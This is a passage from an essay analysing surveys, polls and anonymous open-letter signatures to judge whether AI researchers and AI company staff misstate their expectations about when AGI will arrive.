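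Müller and Bostrom tested whether non-respondents expected later dates. They chose 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two highly cited authors gave an average date of about 2025, which was 25 years earlier than their group's median. The one person from the philosophy conference gave a date several decades later than that group's median. (The paper's figures imply either 2083 or 2103, so one of them must be a misprint.) Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates. That is fair, but three answers from 28 people are weak evidence either way.

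The two highly cited authors may just as well have been busy as keeping quiet about short timelines. Prominent people tend to answer fewer surveys, and in 2023 researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invitees in general.

Grace and colleagues did more to prevent the problem. Their invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to make it harder for people to choose whether to take part based on their opinions. They tested the $50 payment on a small group and extended it to everyone when it raised the response rate. The emails still gave clues to the topic, because they named some of the team and linked to earlier surveys, which were well known by then. O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI Impacts as an organisation with a focus on existential risk, and they object to its questions about how likely human extinction is. Researchers who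 share that view may well have deleted the invitation. However, only a small share of respondents had thought a great deal about HLMI, which suggests that enthusiasts were not heavily overrepresented.

Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents and found that the largest difference was in where people worked. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of non-respondents worked in industry. Then about 18% of respondents did, and about 28% of everyone invited. If industry researchers expected HLMI ten years earlier than academics, correcting for their underrepresentation would make the average date about one year earlier. The two groups would have to differ by about a century for the correction to move the average by ten years.

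That correction works only if the industry researchers who answered have similar views to those who didn't. If the company staff with the shortest timelines are also the most bound by confidentiality, reweighting can't recover their views.

In the 2023 survey, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. People most often skipped the version of a question that asked for the years in which the job of AI researcher would become fully automatable, and nearly 10% left it blank. Those who skipped it may have found it uncomfortable or just hard to answer.

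### Pressure that respondents have already absorbed

A promise of anonymity removes the fear of what others will do with an answer, but it doesn't change how other people have already shaped the belief behind it. In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, anonymity protects against reputational influence but not informational influence. Suppose that Dana's professors all treated talk of AGI as unserious when she was a student, and she reasonably concluded that it must be far off. She would sincerely answer 2060 on an anonymous survey.

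This probably describes many respondents, given how few of them had thought hard about the date. Someone without a worked-out view is likely to adopt a number from colleagues. They then sincerely believe it, so comparing their public and anonymous answers won't reveal the pressure behind it.

One large difference in the 2023 survey might have arisen in this way. Respondents who were undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those who studied elsewhere, and Asian graduates also gave earlier dates than North American ones in 2016 and 2022. They published at the same conferences and received the same promise of anonymity as everyone else, so neither expertise nor secrecy is an obvious explanation. They may have picked up different assumptions about technology when they were young. They may also work in different research areas or have read the question differently, and the survey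 can't distinguish between these explanations.

The sudden shift between 2022 and 2023 may have a similar explanation. Over those fourteen months, the expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. Grace and colleagues also asked in both years about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, most of which respondents expected within about ten years. Those forecasts moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers had simply learned that AI was progressing faster, one might expect the task forecasts to have moved by a similar proportion. Something else seems to have affected the HLMI forecast more, and the obvious candidate is that after ChatGPT it became normal for scientists to predict AGI within a couple of decades. Another explanation is that ChatGPT persuaded researchers that a single system could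 be general, which would bring the HLMI forecast closer without much change to the task forecasts.

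## What researchers think their colleagues believe

People learn what their colleagues think mostly from what those colleagues say, so if many researchers hide their real timelines, their colleagues should misjudge those timelines. Widespread misjudgement of this kind is called pluralistic ignorance. A survey can detect it by anonymously asking respondents whether they agree with a statement, then asking them to guess what percentage of their colleagues will agree.

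If 12 of the 20 people in a department privately agree that "HLMI will probably exist by 2045" but only four ever say so, an anonymous survey will find 60% agreement, while colleagues who go by what they have heard may guess 20%. If only four privately agree but they give most of the talks and interviews, the survey will find 20% and colleagues may guess 60%. Guesses that are too low may therefore mean that people who agree are keeping quiet, while guesses that are too high may mean that those who agree speak up more than others, or that some people endorse the statement in public but doubt it in private.

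Psychologists have long compared people's own views with what they believe others think. In studies published in 1993, Prentice and Miller asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with campus drinking and how comfortable the average student was. Students rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the studies to test AI simulations of the participants. If everyone had judged correctly, the two averages would have matched. Students who misjudged others in this way also tended to feel more alienated and to act less on their views.

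The comparison can fail to detect misstatement. If the twelve people in the department talk frankly with each other and are guarded only with journalists, they will all correctly guess 60%.

Philosophers applied the method to a whole academic field before AI researchers did. In November 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed philosophers' views and at the same time ran a "metasurvey" in which 727 people, 438 of them professional philosophers, predicted the results. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports that 47% of the 1,974 philosophers the main survey targeted responded, which is about three times the rate in the AI Impacts surveys. Bourget and Chalmers (2013) conclude in *What do philosophers believe?* that philosophers have "quite inaccurate beliefs" about which views are common in their profession.

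### The NLP Community Metasurvey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey copied the philosophers' design and ran in May and June 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. It targeted people who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 met that condition, about 5% of the 6,323 eligible people. Among those 327, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry. Leaving an email address was optional, so the answers of those who didn't were close to anonymous in the strict sense.

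Respondents marked each of 32 statements "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". Michael and colleagues offered no neutral answer because they wanted people to pick a side, but respondents could say that a question was ill-posed or that they knew too little. The percentages below leave those people out and count weak agreement as agreement. Respondents then guessed what share of the target group would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. To average the guesses, Michael and colleagues treated each as the middle of its band, so "60–80%" counted as 70%.

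| Statement, shortened | Average guess | Actual agreement | Error in the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% | 2 points too low |
| Recent large-scale machine learning is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% | None |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% | 16 points too low |
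| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% | 1 point too high |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% | 30 points too high |

Responses to the two statements that mention AGI show no sign of hidden support or of vocal advocates. Michael and colleagues conclude that AGI was controversial and that researchers knew it. They deliberately didn't define AGI, so some of the controversy may have been about what the term means.

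The accurate averages are weak evidence that researchers know what their colleagues think. Someone with no idea would probably choose the middle band, which counts as 50% and is within 8 points of the truth for both statements. In a longer 2022 version of the paper, Michael and colleagues report that individual guesses across the whole survey were wrong by 18.5 points on average even in the most accurate group of respondents.

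The near-perfect guess about catastrophe is more informative, because 36% is further from 50%. Fear of advanced AI may also be the view in the table that researchers had most reason to hide, since critics had publicly mocked people who held it. If researchers did hide it, their colleagues still guessed accurately how common it was.

The statement about the Industrial Revolution is the only one of the five where respondents clearly underestimated agreement, as they would if support were hidden. However, their guesses were too cautious on almost every subject. Across the 32 statements, actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%, but average guesses ranged only from 35% to 73%. In a straight-line fit to the 32 statements, the average guess rises by about 4.4 points for every 10 points of actual agreement. The fitted guess for a statement with 73% agreement is 57%, which matches the average guess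 for the Industrial Revolution statement, so ordinary caution is enough to explain the error.

Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues accepted the statement about scaling, which means using more data and computing power, but only 17% did. This was the largest error in the survey. The general trend between actual and guessed agreement explains only part of it, since that trend predicts a guess of about 33%. The error also ran in the opposite direction from the claim that academics hide their optimism about AI. Either a minority who believed in scaling were very visible, or some researchers sounded more convinced in public than they were.

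Respondents underestimated how common private doubts were on a subject unrelated to AGI. Although 67% agreed that most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, on average they guessed that 48% would. Michael and colleagues suggest that people with this view may be less likely to voice it in public. Researchers in any field have reasons to keep quiet if they think their colleagues' work is poor.

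### Misjudging colleagues who hide nothing

Social media can produce an error like the one about scaling even when everyone posts sincerely. Only 18% of the respondents regularly posted about NLP on Twitter, while another 58% followed the discussion there without posting much. If the 17% who believed in scaling posted about it a little over four times as often as everyone else, they would write 47% of the posts about it. A reader who took those posts as a fair sample would arrive at the average guess. Respondents were probably more exposed to this effect than the field as a whole, since 37% of them had heard about the survey through Twitter.

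Michael and colleagues offer another innocent explanation. Respondents may have imagined a field with more industry researchers than the sample had, and companies were the main promoters of scaling. That probably explains only part of the error. A mixture of academics and industry researchers can reach 47% agreement only if at least one of the groups does. If 47% of the industry respondents had believed in scaling, fewer than 9% of the others could have, a difference of more than 38 points. The strongest link that Michael and colleagues found between any answer and any personal characteristic was a difference of only 24 points, between academics and industry researchers on whether private firms had too much influence.

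The 17% figure could be wrong, because only 327 of the 6,323 people whose views respondents were guessing answered the survey. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, and researchers in Asia were badly underrepresented. Still, the guess of 47% would be right only if almost half of the people who didn't answer believed in scaling.

People also judge a field by the part of it they know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. For "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", AI safety researchers averaged 1.86, while academics and engineers averaged about 3. A safety researcher who assumes the rest of the field thinks like her immediate colleagues will overestimate how many people take AGI seriously, and an engineer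 who makes the same assumption may underestimate it.

The choice of statements also affects how accurate the guesses are. One of the survey's organisers writes in *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post about the results, that people who tested early versions kept pushing the team towards wordings that seemed controversial. If people think the field is divided over a statement, they will guess that about 50% of their colleagues agree with it, and they will be badly wrong whenever the field turns out not to be divided. A commenter on the post added that "plausible" could mean a 1% chance to one reader and merely "not impossible" to another. Someone who reads the word loosely and assumes that colleagues read it strictly will underestimate how many of them agree, which might account for some of the error about the Industrial Revolution.

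Michael and colleagues say the anonymous answers are best seen as a mixture of private belief and signalling, since some people may agree with a statement because they identify with the camp that usually makes it, or disagree because they dislike that camp. Someone might reject the statement about scaling, for example, because the companies promoting it irritate them. Michael and colleagues argue that signalling affects people's answers and their guesses about others' answers equally, so comparing the two is still meaningful. That holds only if respondents expect others to signal as much as they do.

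Respondents' confidence was a poor guide to how accurately they guessed their colleagues' views. The 5% who were completely confident had the largest average error, 20.9 points, although the difference from most other groups could easily be due to chance. This is a reason for caution about anyone who is certain of what colleagues secretly believe, including Leahy and Alfour, whose evidence was private conversations.

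### Newer studies

The opinions in the 2022 survey are out of date. Researchers' timelines had shortened sharply by the end of 2023, and Michael and colleagues noted that year that views on AGI and scaling might have changed since they collected their answers. Rapid change can also lead researchers to misjudge what their colleagues believe. Someone who last discussed AGI with colleagues in 2022 could have been honestly mistaken about their views a year later.

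Grace and colleagues included some questions about other people's views in their 2023 survey, but these can't reveal pluralistic ignorance among researchers. Asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of 671 respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question was about people in general, so respondents may have been thinking of the public. In the same survey, 70% thought AI safety research should have a higher priority than it does, so a researcher who attributed such concerns to misunderstanding would have been wrong about many colleagues.

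The research company AE Studio used the paired questions in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on about 125 researchers who work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The company ran a parallel survey of effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their time and money. They predicted that their community would favour longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, their actual views were spread fairly evenly and leaned slightly against it. As with scaling in NLP, people overestimated support for a view that prominent members of their community were known for.

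The alignment researchers also expected their community to see making AI safer and making it more capable as incompatible, but on the whole the respondents didn't. These results depend heavily on who answered. One commenter thought many respondents were more junior than the phrase "alignment researcher" suggests. If so, some of the predictions may have described the wider community more accurately than the answers did.

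In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results*, someone recalled filling in a survey of AI safety and strategy researchers in August 2020. They gave 65% to outcomes that they expected respected peers to put at only 10%, and they felt uneasy that this would make them or their community seem weird. They gave their real probabilities anyway, and they thought the survey was anonymised. In a named interview, the same unease might have led them to give a lower number or to decline.

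Michael and colleagues didn't ask about timelines, but a similar survey could ask respondents for their own median year for AGI and the median they expect from colleagues. If academics gave 2042 and guessed that colleagues would say 2060, that would support the claim that they hide short timelines. If the staff of an AI company gave 2035 and guessed 2029, it would support the claim that staff hide long ones. The test would fail if staff didn't trust the promise of anonymity, because they would give the year their colleagues give in public and guess the same year for those colleagues. Their answers would then look like honest agreement.

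## Anonymous polls and signatures from AI company staff

Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in February 2020 that OpenAI employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, mostly for fun. Their estimates varied widely, but about half thought AGI was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035.

The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors in 2016 and 2022 both gave a median of around 2060 for HLMI, so well before ChatGPT appeared, half of OpenAI's staff had timelines about 25 years shorter than the field's median. Selection alone could explain the gap without anyone misstating their views, because people who thought AGI was a lifetime away had little reason to join a company founded to build it. The result is also little guide to the views of the other half, some of whom may have expected AGI in 2040 and others never. Colleagues who treat a vote as a game have little reason to lie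 or to think hard about their answers.

In 2026 Anthropic polled some of its staff on a narrower question, and much more depended on the answer.

### Sixteen employees at Anthropic

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the argument was that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

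None of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, according to a summary by SmarterX, an AI education company. The same people reported that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%. Both answers can be true, since a tool can more than double a person's output without being able to replace them. The average depends heavily on the highest answer. If only one person reported 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%.

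In its original review, METR (2026) judged that these results provided little evidence and that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so this judgment applies to the first version.

Sixteen unanimous answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random from all its researchers, finding none who thought the model could do the job would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 17% of its researchers thinking it could.

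Any pressure on these employees probably pushed them to understate what AI could do, whereas the usual accusation is that company staff exaggerate how fast it is advancing. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 under AI Safety Level 3, one of its graded sets of safeguards. According to SmarterX, the next level applies to AI that can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. A "yes" would therefore have weakened Anthropic's case for Level 3 and could have led to more expensive safeguards. Anthropic was also asking the questions, and in a group of 16 even an unnamed "yes" might be easy to trace. Nobody has shown that any employee understated AI's abilities for these reasons.

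The survey is almost useless as a guide to timelines, because Anthropic asked about one model with modest improvements to the tools around it. An employee who expected the next Claude model to replace junior researchers could honestly have answered "no".

Anthropic later reported a larger poll, of 130 staff on Slack, for its Claude Mythos model. More responses reduce noise, but people answering on their employer's messaging system have less reason to feel anonymous than people answering an outside survey.

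### METR's own staff

Between February and April 2026, METR also asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics, founders and its own staff, how much AI tools had increased the value of their work. METR distinguishes value from speed. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week has gained a lot of speed, but little value if the dashboard barely matters to her project. The median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording, and the median on speed was 3 times.

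METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any subgroup. In an early 2025 METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff may remember that result and correct their answers by a sensible amount or by too much. METR also suggests that its staff do different work, or that they are less able to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. It weakly favors the explanation that they are correcting sensibly.

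METR's best-known finding on this subject is that AI helps less than people think, and its staff gave answers consistent with that. This looks like what Kuran and Sunstein call informational influence, which could also affect staff at a company whose leaders and internal demonstrations all suggest rapid progress.

Reputational influence could also have lowered the METR answers. An employee who reported a tenfold gain to the colleagues running the survey would have contradicted work for which METR is known. METR doesn't mention this possibility, though it says its list of explanations is incomplete. It would like to see a similar survey run inside the major AI companies, which would show whether their staff tend to report larger gains.

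The survey also gives a reason not to assume that private answers are accurate. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change, though they may well have believed their answers. The sample was also far from typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while its own staff and their contacts responded much more often.

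### Safety specialists and start-up founders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on catastrophic risk, polled people due to attend. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers used it. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045.

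Two to three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for a milestone that should be easier to reach, since it leaves out physical work. The choice of invitees explains this 17-year gap better than fear of an audience does, because neither group was speaking publicly. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 is less likely to make a career of preventing AI catastrophes. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people from a single circle and asked them to read memos by its leading members. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos.

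Giving an early date carries little social risk in that group. If anyone felt awkward, it was probably the attendee who expected AGI in 2060, and she could refuse to let the organisers publish her answer.

Even so, the poll is some evidence against the idea that short timelines are mainly a sales pitch. If they were, AI safety specialists should expect AGI much later than the company leaders who profit from it. The specialists' median was about 2033, and such leaders often say 2030. The evidence would be stronger if the two groups had little contact, but many safety specialists have worked at AI companies or know people who work there.

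Founders and investors have more money at stake. In November 2025, more than 300 people at the Cerebral Valley conference in San Francisco answered an anonymous poll, and founders of AI companies were the largest group. Alex Heath reports in *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race*, a column syndicated by The Verge, that they were asked when an independent committee of experts would declare that AGI had arrived, as an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft requires. The most common answer was 2030.

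Heath thought this suggested a lack of faith in near-term progress, although company leaders also give dates like 2030 to show their confidence. He acknowledged that the committee complicates the question, since neither company had told him who would sit on it or how it would decide. Founders may therefore have added time for disagreement over the decision, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists may have done. Heath gives medians for the questions about revenue and share value, but the "top answer" here seems to mean the most common one, which can be well before the median, as in Dana's forecast.

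The founders may not have thought much about when AGI will arrive either. *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears* (Renbarger, Weber and Dotan, 2025), an account from the conference's organiser, describes AGI as fading from the conversation. People who have lost interest in a subject may repeat the date they hear most often. Most respondents also ran or funded start-ups, so their answers are a poor substitute for those of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

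### A survey about speaking up

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns to protect employees who raise concerns, invites staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. An ethics board at Coventry University has approved the survey, which covers what concerns people know of, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for reporting them. AIWI doesn't ask for AGI dates, but its planned report could help show what consequences staff expect from disagreeing.

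AIWI has gone further than most pollsters to make its promise of anonymity believable. It says it doesn't record IP addresses, and advises people to answer on a personal device and a private network. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI also says it won't rank companies, so nobody can help or hurt an employer by answering.

These precautions make it harder to keep impostors out. AIWI plans to check respondents with trivia that only insiders would know and to look for inconsistent answers. It also says it will monitor "metadata on survey completion", although the same page promises to collect no metadata. That contradiction might deter cautious engineers from taking the survey. People with a grievance may be overrepresented among those who do respond, since they have the most reason to answer a whistleblowers' organisation.

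### Who signed without a name

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, some of them anonymously, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation.

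Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two of the eight who had left their companies. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

Two years later, a far larger group of staff signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers and said they didn't want a pause, but wanted governments to be able to arrange one if necessary.

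On 28 July 2026, the day the statement appeared, the list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy a GitHub user made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anonymous signers still gave an employer, so the signatures can be counted by company.

| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
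| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| All | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

No current OpenAI employee signed the 2024 letter by name, but 272 signed the 2026 letter. The most likely reason is that signing had become much safer. The 2024 signers accused their own industry of having strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. The 2026 signers, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, asked a government for help. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes endorsements from both companies. The earlier signers don't seem to have been shut out of the industry either. At least three of the seven names on the 2024 letter also appear on the 2026 list: Nanda at Google, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler at Anthropic.

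Google's anonymous share is about twice OpenAI's, too large a difference to be due to chance. Google's staff may have felt less protected by their management, although senior figures at Google DeepMind signed too. Meta's low share doesn't fit that explanation well, but it comes from only 62 people.

### What a missing name reveals

People who sign a statement anonymously expect some harm from giving their names, or at least see no benefit in it. Their anonymity doesn't reveal who they think might harm them. Anthropic endorsed the statement, and its chief executive and several co-founders signed it, yet 128 of its staff signed anonymously. They are very unlikely to have feared that management would punish them for agreeing with it. They may have been worried about strangers on the internet, a future employer or a visa application, or they may just have preferred privacy.

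A missing name is not always a sign of caution. One OpenAI employee appears on the list as Roon, a well-known online pseudonym. According to a post that thezvi quotes, Roon signed with a real name, and the organisers used the pseudonym because they thought it was "cooler".

Anonymous signatures are in one respect better evidence of sincerity than named ones. Once a chief executive has signed, an employee who privately disagrees may add her name to please him, a form of preference falsification. Nobody can reward her for an anonymous signature. The 128 anonymous signers at Anthropic were therefore probably sincere, while the 405 named ones may include a few who signed to please the chief executive.

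But the signers didn't have to state a date, so an anonymous signature isn't evidence that someone is hiding one. The statement describes the leading companies' belief that they "could be close" to automating AI research and warns of a real risk that progress will outrun human control. Dana, whose median is 2040, could sign that, and so could a colleague who expects AGI in 2060 and likes to plan ahead. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, signed although he thinks that trying to pace AI could do more harm than good. He wrote that if somebody is going to try, he would rather they had planned it first.

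Thezvi reads the list as proof that many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are "terrified" of what might follow, a reading that goes well beyond what all 1,134 people signed. Some signatories certainly are terrified. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that he was "quite scared of the pace of progress", and Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race".

The mild wording could also hide stronger views. Thezvi argues that the organisers went about as far as they could without losing important signers, and Nate Soares of MIRI complains that the wording understates the danger. A signer who thinks AI will probably escape human control has publicly endorsed a milder claim than she believes, and so has slightly misreported her belief by Kuran and Sunstein's definition.

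People who didn't sign are a bigger problem for inferring staff timelines. Thezvi quotes a tally by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with each company's headcount on LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. An engineer who privately thinks AGI is 30 years away has little reason to demand emergency brakes, so she probably didn't sign, but neither did people who never saw the statement, disagreed with it or dislike open letters. We therefore can't use the list to test the accusation that company staff hide long timelines.

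### Dates in the comments

Seventy of the signers left public comments, and very few mentioned a date. Michael Tontchev, who leads a safety evaluation team at Meta, gave the clearest one. He wrote under his own name that he thinks superhuman AI is likely within 3 to 10 years, or between 2029 and 2036. The later end of that range is well after the dates that company leaders usually give.

Two other named staff members mention a number of years without quite giving a forecast. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion (runaway improvement of AI by AI) "plausible within the next two years". Mathieu Lariviere of Meta called the next five years "the critical window" for reducing AI's risks, adding that he was not speaking for the company.

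The comment closest to a disclosure came from an unnamed Anthropic employee, who wrote that politicians and others outside the companies often suspect that AI's abilities are marketing. Inside the companies, according to this person, the debate is whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four". That would mean 2028 or 2030, which is close to what company leaders say in public. But this is only one person's account of the debate, and colleagues who expect it to take 20 years may not join in.

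Another anonymous comment, from Meta, is closer to what critics of the industry would expect staff to hide. The writer thinks people have exaggerated the security capabilities of the most advanced models, but still worries that moderately capable ones could attack hospitals and schools. None of the 65 named commenters wrote anything similar. This is a single remark about hacking, so it hardly bears on AGI dates, but an employee might well prefer not to sign a doubt like this.

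Only 5 of the 267 anonymous signers (about 2%) left a comment, compared with 7.5% of the named signers. A comment can reveal its writer's identity through style or detail, and people who withhold their names are probably also careful about what they write.

Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped the list would change what staff know about each other. He wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies can all see that the others also want to slow down. He called this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing. Kuran's model suggests this remedy for a workplace where each person is waiting for the others to speak. Anonymous signatures help because they raise the visible count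 without exposing anyone.

The list reveals views on policy, though, and its signers make up about 4% of the staff at three companies. An employee who assumes the signers are typical could overestimate how many colleagues share their fears, much as NLP researchers overestimated how many of their peers believed in scaling.

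## Public predictions compared with survey answers

People who publish predictions about AI may be as untypical of their field as people who sign open letters. In 2015, AI Impacts compared several surveys with predictions that people had volunteered in public, using a dataset that MIRI had compiled. For similar groups of people, the survey dates for human-level AI were roughly zero to two decades later than the public predictions. AI Impacts called the comparison rough and did not try to control for most variables. It put the typical gap at "roughly a decade" in one place and at less than a decade in another, and the method probably can't support a more precise estimate.

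Surveys produced later dates than public statements, which counts against the idea that AI researchers as a group hide short timelines. If they did, the survey dates should have been earlier. Some researchers may still have been hiding short timelines, if something else made public dates earlier by more than the hiding made them later.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had made a similar comparison with the same dataset and also found that surveys gave later dates. AI Impacts objected that all of their survey data came from 1973, while most of their other predictions came from recent decades, so changes in AI between those periods could explain any difference. It added that very early public predictions were, if anything, usually more optimistic than later ones. A comparison limited to the 1970s would therefore have shown a larger gap, though it would have relied on very few statements.

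### Why early dates reach the public more often

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists five reasons why public predictions might be biased toward early dates, none of which involves anyone saying something they don't believe.

People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though that hardly reflects what most people think. This tendency makes people more likely to state very early or very late AGI dates publicly.

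People also worry more about events that are close. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years therefore has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to buy that book.

Compilers of predictions can also leave out the sceptical ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. MIRI's dataset originally counted this as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor, who was just as definite that it wouldn't happen. The dataset also contained several estimates of 70 years from people who had apparently been choosing between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". It counted only the first answer as a prediction, so the recorded date depended on the number in the question. AI Impacts has since tried to correct this.

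Other omissions cannot be corrected. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others will write about something else, so readers won't know their predictions.

The last reason is that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and even more likely to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that the median AGI researcher in the dataset was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside AGI. The dataset has 13 statements made since 2000 by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers, 6 by futurists and 6 by others. If each AGI researcher expected human-level AI 20 years earlier than the other AI researchers did, including them would make the average of the 29 statements by AI researchers about nine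 years earlier than the average of the 16 from outside AGI.

AGI researchers may have predicted earlier dates because they knew more, and AI Impacts says this explanation is hard to rule out. It treats the two-decade gap as roughly the most that selection could explain.

AI Impacts expected the first four of these biases to be much weaker in surveys. People don't need a striking opinion to be surveyed, they mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions, and anonymous answers bring them no publicity. AI Impacts therefore used the gap between surveys and public statements to estimate the combined effect of these four biases, which it put at under a decade.

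That step assumes that surveys and statements have no reason to differ other than publication bias. AI Impacts said it knew of no other reason, but deliberate exaggeration would be one. So "under a decade" is better read as an estimate of the combined effect of publication bias and net exaggeration. If some speakers gave dates earlier than they believed and others gave later ones, the two would partly cancel. The estimate also covers a period when few of the people making predictions ran companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

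### Dates on the record in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, most of the dates that made the news came from company leaders. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared several of them with the views of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a later one from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made two further statements, one in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and one in writing in February 2025.

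| Source of the date | When | What would exist | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | August 2023 | A model that seems like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation | 2025 or 2026 ("could") |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | 2030 ("100%") |
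| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Early 2025 | AGI | January 2029, the end of Trump's term ("probably") |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2025 | The equivalent of a new country of highly intelligent people | "Possibly" 2026 or 2027, "almost certainly" by 2030 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | A model that fully trains its own successor | End of 2028 (at least 60%) |
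| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 (50%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April and May 2026 | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (50%, if AGI comes before 2100) |

Hardly any two rows describe the same milestone. Clark's milestone concerns engineering at one company, so it could be reached while surgeons and plumbers still have plenty of work. HLMI also requires machines that can do those jobs.

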